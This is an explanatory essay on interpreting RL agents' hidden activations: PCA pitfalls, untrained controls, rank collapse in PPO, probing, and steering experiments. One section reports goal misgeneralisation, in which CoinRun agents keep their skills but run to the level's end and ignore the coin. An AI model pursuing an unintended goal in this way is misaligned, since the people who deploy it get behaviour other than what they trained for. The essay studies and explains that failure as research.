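The replies were mixed. One commenter called these "good criticisms that don't justify the title" and argued that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain all the information the network needs for its prediction. The last hidden layer certainly contains all that information, since it is the readout's only input. However, knowing that the information is somewhere in the layer does not help a researcher choose which two directions to plot.

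A second reply was that finding the right concepts is valuable even if the network combines them differently. Learning that a network represents red squares is useful, whether the network treats "red square" as one feature or two. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would apply to individual units, which describe the activations perfectly but are still hard to interpret. They think the whole task is to work out which combinations the network uses.

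Other commenters suggested removing or changing a feature to see whether the output changes. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that such interventions give some evidence of a causal role but may not distinguish the direction the network uses from a similar one. They also agreed that their examples are not conclusive, and said this is why the title includes "may be".

They seem to be right about the general problem, since the three-unit example shows that activations alone cannot reveal which directions the network uses. Their remedies all add information about the rest of the network: better assumptions about how it computes, activations or gradients from several layers, or the weights themselves. Adding layers is not always enough because, as one commenter noted, if the next layer only rotates the unused curve, the curve appears in both layers. For a plot of actions, the missing information is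 easy to get from the readout's weights, which show exactly which directions in the last hidden layer affect the choice.

### Choosing the view from the readout

The simplest remedy is to project the activations onto the differences between the readout's weights. For two actions, A and B, this means computing

z_A − z_B = (w_A − w_B)·h + b_A − b_B

for every recorded state. Positive values mean that A is greedy and negative values mean that B is. In the three-unit network, this difference is 1 for every A state and −1 for every B state, both before and after the rescaling. It is best to plot the difference itself and not to divide the weights by their length first, as for a principal component. That division would make the gap 2 in the original network and 40 in the rescaled one.

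For the grid network, the difference between "right" and "up" is h₂ − h₁ + 0.5, which does not depend on distance to the goal, even though that distance accounted for 90% of the variance. The difference is 1.5 at both the left-middle and top-middle squares, although the first is three moves from the goal and the second only one. It is −0.5 at both the bottom-middle and right-middle squares, and 0.5 at the centre. With the replacement readout from the earlier example, the difference is h₁ + h₂ − 5, which depends only on the direction that tracked distance to the goal.

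With K actions, at most K − 1 directions affect the probabilities, so most directions in a large layer make no difference to the choice. Ignoring variance and treating every direction as equally important would therefore not solve the problem, because it would fill the analysis with noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in the two-output network with the easy and hard features, all but two of the 64 dimensions are irrelevant to behaviour.

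Three actions can be shown in a flat plot of two differences, such as z₁ − z₃ and z₂ − z₃, where the borders between actions are straight lines. Eighteen actions need 17 dimensions, so any single plot leaves some of them out. Plotting one pair of actions at a time, using only the states where the network chose one of the two, avoids the overlap.

Taking differences also discards anything that raises all the scores equally. In a DQN, this includes much of the information about how good the situation is. Using the average of the readout's weight vectors as another axis keeps this information. If the layer also feeds a separate value output, that output's weights can serve as an axis too.

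Earlier layers have no fixed readout, because nonlinear steps come between them and the logits. For these layers, researchers can use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each unit would change a logit difference. A commenter on the x² example pointed out that applying PCA to the gradients recovers the direction that matters, because the gradient is always a multiple of the output weights. Similarly, in the last hidden layer of a policy network, the gradient of z_A − z_B is w_A − w_B for every input, but in earlier layers it can vary between inputs.

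In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) developed a more thorough version of this idea. Working backwards from the output, they apply PCA to each layer, drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then compute how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer's features, drop directions that have no effect and scale the others by the size of their effect. In the three-unit network, this removes the two irrelevant units and keeps the one that determines the output, whatever its original scale.

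The method found more computationally relevant features than PCA in a network trained on modular arithmetic and in an image classifier, but it brought no substantial improvement in two small language models. It also adds little to a plot of the last hidden layer. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) derives that when the steps between layers are linear, the new coordinates of each layer are the principal components of the final outputs. The readout is linear, so applying the method to the last hidden layer amounts to running PCA on the logits.

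Plotting the activations along the readout directions solves the problem of missing directions. However, it is unsurprising when the greedy actions separate in this plot, because its axes are the logit differences that determine the colours. Separation is more informative in a PCA plot, where the colours could have mixed.

The distribution of points within the view can still be informative. If the logit differences form two tight clumps far from zero, the network treats the states for each action alike and rarely comes close to a tie. A continuous spread across zero shows many near-ties. Colouring the points by an expert's action shows whether the network's mistakes lie near the border or deep inside the wrong region. A useful second axis is the leading component of the variance left after removing the readout's directions. On the grid, that axis would show the distance to the goal.

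## Comparing trained, untrained and collapsed networks

The simplest way to find out how much of a plot comes from training is to repeat the analysis on an untrained control, a network of the same design with random weights, using the same inputs. If a pattern appears in both plots, training is not needed to explain it. Any network with a linear readout separates its own greedy actions, so a fair comparison requires colouring the points with labels from another source.

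### A robot arm coloured by reward

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues made this comparison in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, using a simulated Kuka robot arm that has to lift an object out of a tray. The agent can take a small step in either direction along any of three axes or take no step, which gives it seven possible actions. Each episode lasts 40 actions. The reward is slightly negative, approaches zero as the gripper nears the object, and is large and positive when the arm lifts it. The object always lies in the same place in the easier version of the task, while its position and orientation change every episode in the harder version.

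The researchers trained two kinds of policy network. One processed camera images through three convolutional layers and a dense layer of 64 units. The other received short codes from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. They had already trained the autoencoder on 10,000 images of the arm moving at random. The policy that received codes needed only two dense layers, of 32 and 64 units. In both policy networks, the 64-unit layer fed one output for the action probabilities and another for the state's value.

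The code-fed agents learned much faster than the image-fed agents. After 10,000 episodes of the easier task, they succeeded almost every time, while the image-fed agents succeeded about 20% of the time. On the harder task, the code-fed agents succeeded nearly 40% of the time, and the image-fed agents learned nothing useful.

For the plots, McInroe and colleagues recorded three successful episodes, giving at most 120 points, and projected the 64-unit activations onto three principal components. They coloured the points by reward, not by action. Both kinds of trained network placed states with similar rewards near each other. The untrained code-fed network did this about as well with each of four ways of drawing the random weights, two of them deliberately unusual. The untrained image-fed network did not group states by reward.

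They concluded that the codes were already organised before they reached the policy. This is convincing, because a random layer tends to preserve the distances between its inputs. If a layer has p units whose weights are random with mean 0 and variance 1/p, the expected squared distance between the weighted sums for inputs x and y is exactly ‖x − y‖². With normally distributed weights and 64 units, the actual value typically differs from this by about √(2/64), or 18%. Replacing negative sums with zero roughly halves the squared distance between nearby inputs, but does so for all such pairs. So if similar codes have similar rewards, codes that produce similar activations will also have similar rewards.

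Camera images are less helpful inputs because the distance between two images is a poor guide to how close the gripper is to the object. If a small gripper appears in two images at places that don't overlap, the images differ by about the same amount however far apart those places are. This is probably why the untrained network that took images as input looked disordered.

### Whether organisation has to come first

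McInroe and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that an agent needs a well-organised internal representation before it can learn to choose good actions. Their main evidence is a series of plots of the image-fed agent on the easier task, taken every 5,000 episodes. The points became less scattered between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, and the agent's success rate also began to improve after episode 5,000. Both changes fall between the same two snapshots, so the plots can't show which came first, and learning to act may have organised the layer.

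The results from the code-fed agents are also inconclusive. These agents had organised layers from the start and learned faster, but their smaller input, simpler network and pretrained autoencoder could each have helped.

The researchers did three training runs per setting and judged the plots by eye. If an ordered layer is a prerequisite for learning, a single agent that learned with a disordered layer would refute the claim, but three runs give little chance of finding one. A pattern that appears in all three runs could still have a true frequency as low as 37%, since a pattern that common would appear in all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

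Colouring by reward adds another difficulty, because training the value output pushes the shared layer towards ordering states by expected return, whether or not choosing an action requires it. A network could in principle sort its inputs by the right action and still look disordered when coloured by reward. On the harder task, the code-fed agents had organised layers throughout but failed more than half the time. The experiment supports only the claim that order by reward accompanied learning in these runs. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to score the order every few hundred episodes, over dozens of runs, and see whether it regularly rises before performance does.

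### Memory that needs no training

Untrained networks can look even more capable when they have a memory. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studied recurrent networks on 14 small tasks with known best strategies. Ten involved predicting the next observation, such as a coin toss. In the other four, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The best strategy is Bayes-optimal, meaning it starts from the true probabilities of different situations and updates them correctly after each observation. To predict a coin of unknown bias, for instance, an agent only has to remember how many heads and tails have come up.

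The researchers tested whether the trained networks worked internally in the same way as the optimal agent. They projected each network's memory, a list of 64 or 512 numbers, onto two to four principal components, to match the number of values in the optimal agent's state. They then trained one small network to translate the projected memory into the optimal agent's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. State dissimilarity is the error of this translation. Output dissimilarity measures how much the predictions or choices change when one agent continues from the other's translated state.

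Trained agents behaved almost exactly like the optimal ones. Their state dissimilarity was low in almost all cases, but often not significantly lower than that of untrained agents, although the outputs did distinguish the trained agents from the untrained ones.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which a large random recurrent network sends each history of inputs along its own path through memory. Suppose a memory holds a single number, and each coin toss halves it, then adds 1 for heads or nothing for tails. Starting from zero, the sequence heads-tails-heads ends at 1.25, tails-heads-heads at 1.5 and heads-heads-tails at 0.75. Every sequence of a given length ends at a different number, so a flexible translator can recover the number of heads even though the memory was never trained. An untrained readout would still make poor predictions from that number.

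Translating back is harder because the optimal agent's state is "two heads, one tail" after all three sequences, so it doesn't determine whether the memory should be 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5. Similarly, the optimal agent's states did not always accurately reproduce the trained networks' outputs. The researchers attribute this to training, which doesn't directly reward a network for discarding details it doesn't need.

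High explained variance was not a sign of training either. The two to four components explained 93–98% of the variance before training and 88–97% after, and the figure was higher before training in ten of the 14 tasks.

A language model shows the opposite pattern. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the small model Pythia-160M with three randomly initialised copies on the same 88 articles. In the copies, the first component explains about 4–5% of the variance at every layer. In the trained model, it explains more than 90% in several middle layers but only 6% after the final normalisation, just before the readout. A percentage for one layer of a trained network is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for the same layer of an untrained one.

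### A random policy in a simulated fruit fly

Choosing components after looking at the data is another reason to use a control. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* searched the 45 possible pairs among the first ten components for the one that best matched an artificial fly's movements. The best of 45 pairs will usually show some correlation by chance, so the researchers ran the same search on a policy with random weights. They also predicted the direction of later turns from each policy's activity, and from body sensors alone.

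| Measure | Trained policy | Random policy | Real flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of best pair with turning speed | 0.153 | 0.021 | 0.191 |
| Correlation of best pair with forward speed | 0.413 | 0.113 | 0.429 |
| Balanced accuracy for later turns, from network or brain activity | 82% | 54% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy for later turns, from body sensors | 79% | 55% | not tested |

The fly columns come from recordings of a brain region where activity on the left and right sides relates to movement. The network's correlations come from the actor's recurrent memory layer. Two more hidden layers lie between that layer and the action scores, so the correlations don't describe the last hidden layer.

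The trained policy clearly beat the random one, but each training method had only one run. The random policy also made only 1.4 turns a minute, compared with 6.2 for the trained policy, so the comparison mixes a difference in activations with a difference in what the body was doing. Running the random network on the trained agent's recorded observations would have removed this second difference.

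The body-sensor row is a control that tests how well the network's input alone predicts turns. The network's activity predicted them with 82% accuracy, 32 percentage points above chance, but the sensors alone reached 29 points above chance. With another training method, the sensors predicted turns better than any of the network's layers did. Training seems to have changed how the fly moved, so that its posture predicted much of what it would do next.

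*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) controls for the difference in behaviour more directly. It compares 10,000 samples from the trained agent's recurrent network with 10,000 from an untrained one constrained to output the same actions in a maze. Only the trained network's activity varied smoothly with behaviour, so the action sequence alone can't explain that smoothness. However, the researchers built the control from the actions and not the observations, so it may lack smoothness that the maze would produce in any network, trained or not.

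### When every point lands in the same place

A PCA plot is most conclusive when it shows a single point, as it did for the image-fed agent on the harder robot-arm task. The agent's activations were spread out at the start, but by episode 5,000 every recorded input gave the same point, and the agent never recovered.

If the first component has no variance, the conclusion about the whole layer is certain, although most conclusions from three components are uncertain because the layer has many others. PCA orders components by variance, so the later components have no variance either, and the layer must give the same vector h for all the recorded inputs. The logits w·h + b are then the same in all these states, and so are the action probabilities and the estimated value. A better readout would not help, because any function of h would also give the same output for every recorded input.

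Plotting software usually stretches the axes to fit the data, so a layer whose activations differ only by tiny amounts can still look widely spread. Printing the total variance next to the plot avoids this mistake. The recording also has to include different situations, since the points may otherwise coincide just because the inputs were the same.

McInroe and colleagues attribute the collapse to a poor initial representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of network also started the easier task with a disordered layer and still learned.

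### Measuring rank

Between a single point and a layer that uses all its directions equally, there are many intermediate cases. Researchers summarise them with measures of rank, which estimate how many directions the activations effectively use. Let λⱼ be the variance of component j and pⱼ its share of the total. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) gives formulas for two common measures:

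participation ratio = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

entropy-based rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Both equal k when k components have equal variance and the rest have none. A third measure is the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. A fourth is the number needed to reach 99% of the sum of the singular values. These are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so small components count for more.

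| Layer | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank | Components for 99% of variance | Components for 99% of singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid network, five squares (90% and 10%) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete neural collapse, four equally common actions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One component with 90%, 99 others sharing 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 91 | 99 |

The last row shows how much the measures can differ. That layer's participation ratio is close to the grid network's, but the layer needs 91 directions under the 99% rule. A claim that a network has "low rank" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to measure rank.

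Some studies also skip centring, so the mean activation counts as a direction. On the five grid squares, this raises the first direction's share from 90% to 98%. If a layer gives the same nonzero vector for every input, its uncentred rank is 1, but the centred measures are undefined because they divide by the total variance, which is zero.

### How PPO agents collapse

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training algorithm, collects a batch of play and then trains on it several times. It limits how fast the policy changes by counting no further gain from a recorded action once the action's probability has moved by a set proportion. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked the last hidden layer of PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. They measured the layer's rank by the 99% rule, without centring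 the activations.

The policy network's rank eventually declined in five of the six games. It also declined in seven of the eight robot set-ups (four tasks, each with two kinds of hidden unit). Making more passes through each batch sped up the decline. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks.

In a collapsed Atari agent, nearly all the hidden units had died, meaning they output zero for every state. When h = 0, the logit for action k is just the bias b_k. The agent's action probabilities were nearly uniform, so it still seemed to be exploring, but they were the same in every state. A researcher who monitored only the policy's average randomness could easily miss the collapse.

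Moalla and colleagues explain why PPO's limit on policy change doesn't prevent such a failure. Suppose only one hidden unit is still active, with activation φ in state x and 3φ in state y. With two actions and readout weights θ₁ and θ₂, the logits differ by (θ₁ − θ₂)φ in x and 3(θ₁ − θ₂)φ in y. A training step on x that raises θ₁ − θ₂ by ε changes this difference by εφ in x and 3εφ in y. The limit applies to each recorded state separately, so it can stop updates from x but not their effect on y. In a layer with many active directions, updates for different states interfere less.

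Recovery is difficult because dead units pass back no training signal. The networks' ability to learn new, arbitrary targets, tested on saved copies, also dropped sharply around the collapse.

Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes in the hidden layers' values, measured before negative values become zero. On the games Phoenix and Name This Game, the penalty raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and prevented the performance collapse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalty also slows changes in the policy, which might help for other reasons. They limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. At higher ranks, they found no significant relation between rank and how badly PPO's limit on policy changes failed. In the Atari games, trouble seemed to begin at single-digit ranks.

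### Low dimension without collapse

A low rank can also be harmless. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, forced agents to work with very few dimensions by placing a bottleneck after the encoder. If z is the encoder's output, the rest of the network receives only

h = Bᵀz

where B has k columns of length 1 at right angles to each other. The researchers drew B at random once and never trained it. Each setting had ten runs.

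Matching an ordinary agent took two dimensions on the simple control tasks CartPole and Acrobot, and one to three on simplified versions of Atari games. Full Atari games and simulated robots took more, but still far fewer than the 512 or 256 units in the last layers of the agents' encoders.

Part of this follows from the limit on how many directions a readout can use. CartPole has two actions, so a third direction could not improve the scores. Acrobot has three actions, but two directions were still enough. One direction can be enough for three greedy actions, as in the earlier one-unit example, so a rank below the number of actions does not prove that the policy can never choose some of them.

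When k = 2, the bottleneck activations can be plotted in full without PCA. In both Acrobot and the game Freeway, the points lay along a thin band, and the agent's value estimate changed smoothly along it. Points for different actions formed partly overlapping regions. In Freeway, some of that overlap may be noise, since the agent seems to have sampled its actions. When Todorov and Sabatelli allowed three dimensions, the points stayed close to a two-dimensional surface.

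The researchers also measured rank with the singular-value rule. Ordinary agents without a bottleneck often had a fairly low rank and still learned well. But when they let training change B, agents with a wide bottleneck failed on Phoenix, and their rank dropped sharply at the same time. A sudden drop in rank during training is therefore a better warning sign than a low rank.

In one experiment, agents with lower-dimensional activations played better. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on nine Pong agents with fully trainable networks. The four that reached expert level had participation ratios of 13 or less, and the five that did not had ratios of 17 or more. If the ratio were unrelated to success, the two groups would separate completely, in either direction, in 2 of 126 possible arrangements, or 1.6%. The paper acknowledges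 that results from nine agents on one game are only suggestive, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that higher rank is always better.

A researcher can tell collapse from a compact representation by checking whether the action probabilities still vary between states. In a network with complete neural collapse, the layer may have only three active directions for four actions, but the probabilities still vary. If the layer has shrunk to a single point, they are the same in every state.

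### The controls a claim needs

Before concluding that training organised the last hidden layer by action, a researcher should do the following:

1. Run untrained networks on the trained agent's recorded observations, and colour the points by the trained agent's actions.
2. Apply PCA to the raw observations, with the same colours.
3. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, using the time shift within episodes described earlier.
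4. Use several training runs and several random initialisations.

Colouring both plots by the trained agent's actions biases the comparison with an untrained network, because only the trained layer is guaranteed to separate those actions. Two untrained networks would show the same gap if one of them supplied the labels for both. The actions of a separately trained agent are fairer labels, since neither plotted network produced them. Both plots can also be coloured a second time, by the untrained network's actions. If the untrained network then shows the clearer separation, the advantage comes from the source of the labels.

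For the grid network, a plot of the raw observations helps show which structure the network added. On the five squares, column and row each have a variance of 0.5 and are uncorrelated, so neither principal component explains more variance than the other. The hidden layer raises the variance along the direction of distance to the goal from 0.5 to 4.5 and leaves the other direction at 0.5, so the emphasis on distance comes from the network. The actions were already separable in the raw observations, because the greedy action is "right" wherever the row number is at least as high as the column number, and a straight line on the board divides those squares from the rest.

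Shuffling the labels guards against chance and gradual change over time, but it cannot replace the untrained control, because an untrained network's activations, coloured by its own greedy actions, would also beat nearly every shuffled version.

Agreement across five runs is still compatible with a true frequency of 55%, and agreement across ten with 74%, by the same calculation that gave 37% for three. Training ten agents can take a lot of compute, but initialising ten random networks takes almost none, so there is little reason to show only one untrained network.

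## From action groups to goals and causes

A plot that passes all of these controls clearly shows that training organised the last hidden layer by action, but it does not show what goal the agent pursues. Two agents with different goals can choose the same action in every recorded state, and the colours in their plots would then match.

### Two goals and one plot

A corridor has ten squares, numbered from the left, with a coin on square 10. One agent seeks the coin, and another always runs right. They behave identically as long as the coin stays at the right end.

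Their activations can be identical too. Let x be the agent's square and c the coin's, and give both networks the same last hidden layer:

h₁ = max(0, c − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − c)

h₃ = 10 − x

The coin-seeker's readout scores "right" as h₁ and "left" as h₂. The runner's readout scores "right" as h₃ and always scores "left" as 0. In training c = 10, so h₁ equals h₃ and h₂ is zero. The two networks then have the same activation vectors, logits and action probabilities.

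| Coin | Agent | h | Coin-seeker | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | (7, 0, 7) | right | right |
| 10 | 8 | (2, 0, 2) | right | right |
| 4 | 2 | (2, 0, 8) | right | right |
| 4 | 7 | (0, 3, 3) | left | right |

The two agents differ only in the last row. In the third row the coin has moved, but it is still in the runner's path. Because the agents have the same hidden layers, every point would be in the same place in both plots, even for new states. Only the colours of states like the one in the last row would differ.

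Nothing in training favors either readout, or even ensures that the agent learns one of the two goals. A third readout, with the average of h₁ and h₃ as the logit for "right" and h₂ as the logit for "left", would also give the same logits in training. With the coin on square 4, an agent with this readout moves left from square 7 and right from square 5, so it hovers around square 6 and pursues neither goal.

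*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same ambiguity in a real network trained to play the game CoinRun. A coin and a long wall appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the agent's value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% each for the coin and the wall, or it could equally add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

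### What moving the coin revealed

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) carried out the thought experiment. They trained agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand wall at the end of the level, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agents still avoided the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in new situations without pursuing the intended goal.

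An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects has to be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents might have learned either to run right or to head for the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the network's value output was highest just before the wall, and it hardly changed when the researchers added or removed a coin. A plot coloured by estimated value could therefore suggest a goal that the agent's moves contradict.

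Testing a policy in new states can also show that it has no goal. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent rather than an arbitrary policy. It was 99.99% for a policy that reliably went to the wrong square, and 7% for one that had memorised a route and moved at random once the starting square changed.

More varied training remedied the coin problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying its position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

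It is hard to predict how an agent will generalise. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger set of such tests and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

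Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, or first one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and counted which object it reached first. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

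Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs of objects correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although their training did not require them to prefer one object over another.

Agents that finished on the same task also differed according to what they had learned earlier. An agent kept some preference for the shape or colour of its first object even when its second object had neither. In a recording from the final training task, the agents would all walk to the same object, so colouring the points by action would not reveal the difference that Brown and Young found by adding another object.

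In CoinRun, we can test whether the agent is pursuing the coin by placing the coin behind it, putting the coin on a ledge off its path, or removing the coin. The agent's behaviour in these states is enough to tell, without a PCA plot. Activations could be more useful if they showed the agent's target before it acted, but that requires knowing where in the network to look.

### Where a network represents its target

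In 2026, researchers studied an agent that plays Heist, a Procgen game. The player collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the matching locks, and then takes a gem. The agent learned to finish almost every level. Its network has five convolutional layers followed by dense layers, and the researchers fitted linear probes to several of these layers to predict the current target (the next key or the gem) and the direction to move in.

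| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The network follows a design from Hilton and colleagues. In that design, the first two dense layers are hidden and the third is the output layer, with one unit for the value and the rest for the action scores (logits). If the Heist network keeps that arrangement, fc2 is the last hidden layer and fc3 contains the action scores.

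A linear classifier can always recover the greedy action from the last hidden layer, but the probe on fc2 was right only 67.3% of the time, so "direction" is unlikely to mean the greedy action. It might instead mean the move the agent made after sampling, or the next step on the correct route. Several Procgen actions can also produce the same movement, and if the label merges them, a linear classifier may not be able to recover it perfectly.

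The chance-level scores at fc3 are odd. An agent that finishes nearly every level must usually move the right way, and its moves come from the logits, so the logits must carry information about direction. The first layer's score is also odd. The probe on all of conv1a scored 20.0% for the target, although five single channels in that layer each detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the whole layer could have used those channels and ignored the rest. The fitting probably failed in both places, so the low scores are weak evidence that the information is absent.

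The pattern in the layers in between is more believable. Target accuracy peaks at conv3a, well before the last hidden layer, and then falls by more than 20 percentage points, while direction accuracy is highest at fc2. Part of the fall may come from layer size, since a convolutional layer has a value for every channel at every position and so gives a probe many more inputs. Even so, someone who plots only the last hidden layer is looking at a stage where the network seems to have already done much of the work of choosing a target.

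High accuracy for the target also doesn't prove that the probe found a goal. In normal play, the keys left on the screen determine the next target, so a probe that detects "the blue key is still there" would score as well as one that detects "the agent is going for the blue key". The coin and the right-hand wall went together in the same way in CoinRun. Telling the two probes apart requires recorded states where the blue key is present but the agent goes elsewhere.

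### Changing the Heist agent's activations

The researchers then changed the activations and watched where the agent went. They built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. With its activations unchanged, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in conv4a, which moves the whole layer along one fixed direction, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent still found its way through the maze in most trials.

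The researchers traced the effect to strongly negative activations in parts of the maze the agent had yet to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 at the end, as the agent collected the objects. When they set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. The intervention therefore steered the agent by place rather than by object, so it is hard to claim that the researchers had found the network's representation of "green key".

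They also warn that when they changed single channels at one location, most of the successful changes needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such a change shows what the weights can be made to do, but the network may never work that way in ordinary play. The uniform offsets have the same limitation. Setting a region to zero is better evidence because zero is within the normal range, but the network may still never meet an arm with zeros throughout and an uncollected key at its end. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one network.

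*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar attempt. The researcher found no general goal-directed reasoning to redirect, only reflexes tied to particular goals, and could partly retarget those reflexes.

Changing information that a probe can read may also have no visible effect. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A linear probe on the model predicted the share of the task still to be done with an R² of 0.95. The probe's output barely changed when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, so it apparently relied on the images alone.

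They then shifted the activations along the probe's direction, by enough to change its estimate of progress by 20% of the task. The robot's actions came no closer to those from later in the task. They conclude that progress can be read from the activations but not steered through them. However, probes on later layers did not detect the shift, so it may have died out before it could affect anything. The policy could still use progress in a form that this probe missed.

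### Rings in a navigation agent

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) follows a PCA plot with an intervention. The agent crosses mazes of ten by ten squares and sees only the three-by-three block around it. Its recurrent network has a memory of 128 numbers. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can take a shorter route on the next attempt.

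In many of Jin and Jia's plots, the memory states formed a ring. Points with the same direction of travel lay close together, and distance to the goal sometimes matched the distance from the ring's centre. They took this as a hint that the network encodes direction and distance, but noted that a two-dimensional projection can't confirm it.

The way the states were collected could produce rings by itself. The states came from a search for stable cycles, in which the agent repeats the same route and its memory returns to the same values. A smooth sequence that ends where it began is a closed loop, and its projection is usually a closed loop too, whatever the network encodes. Direction of travel changes along the route, so colouring the points by direction would produce orderly arcs around the loop.

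Their next step doesn't depend on the ring. They turned each route into a small image and compared the images with the agent's memory using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each set of variables, that correlate as strongly as possible. The first five to ten pairs had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or more, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks. The method finds some correlation even in noise, which would reach about 0.5 on the data used for fitting, given 4,000 independent samples of 128 memory values and 441 pixels. The trained agent's correlations are clearly above that, but successive memory states are not independent, which raises the level that chance can reach.

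For the intervention, Jin and Jia inserted into the agent the memory state that belonged to the best route through a maze. The typical time to settle on a successful route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. The gain remained when they randomised all directions except those with high correlations. When they randomised only the high-correlation directions, the time returned to about 250 steps.

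This is good evidence that those directions carry useful knowledge of the maze. It is weaker evidence that the agent depends on them, because randomising them removed the benefit of the inserted memory but left the agent no slower than the 250 steps it normally takes without an insertion. In the introduction, Jin and Jia make the stronger claim that disturbing these directions doubled path length and halved success. Either way, they mainly tested directions chosen for their correlation with routes, and did not show that the two or three components in the ring plot affect navigation.

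### Activation paths in damaged networks

In an older experiment, reported in *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three control tasks, including one where a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced. They damaged the networks by setting groups of hidden units to zero, then compared the activations of the intact and damaged networks over an episode. They mapped the activations with UMAP, a nonlinear method related to t-SNE.

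In the healthy agent, the activations followed one path while the pole swung up, then jumped to another path as the cart steadied the pole. During balancing, they alternated between two paths that matched the cart's movements to the left and right. This pattern remained when damage did not affect performance. In two cases where damage halved the return, the activations left the healthy path and the agent dropped the pole.

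Meyes and colleagues conclude that the pattern is essential for solving the task. But a falling pole changes the network's observations, which change its activations, so the agent's failure could have caused the divergence. Feeding the undamaged agent's recorded observations to the damaged network would remove this effect.

The two balancing paths appeared in both hidden layers. The last layer must have a border between pushing left and pushing right, so the split in the first layer is more informative. Meyes and colleagues were surprised that nearly identical states produced very different activations, and suggested that the same state may have a different effect at different times. That can't be true of this network, which has no memory and always gives the same activations for the same observation. A more likely reason is that the network rescales each layer's activations to a standard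 spread, which can magnify small differences when the pole is almost still.

### Testing a component

Hilton and colleagues give a good example of how to test a direction in activation space. They found directions in a middle layer of their CoinRun network that seemed to detect particular hazards, and edited the weights to remove one direction at a time. If their interpretation was right, each edit should make the agent fail at one hazard without affecting its other skills.

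| Network | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Lost to left-moving enemies | Lost to right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The researchers tested each network on 10,000 levels, and the results fit the prediction well. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise in the last column. The edited network was only partly blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

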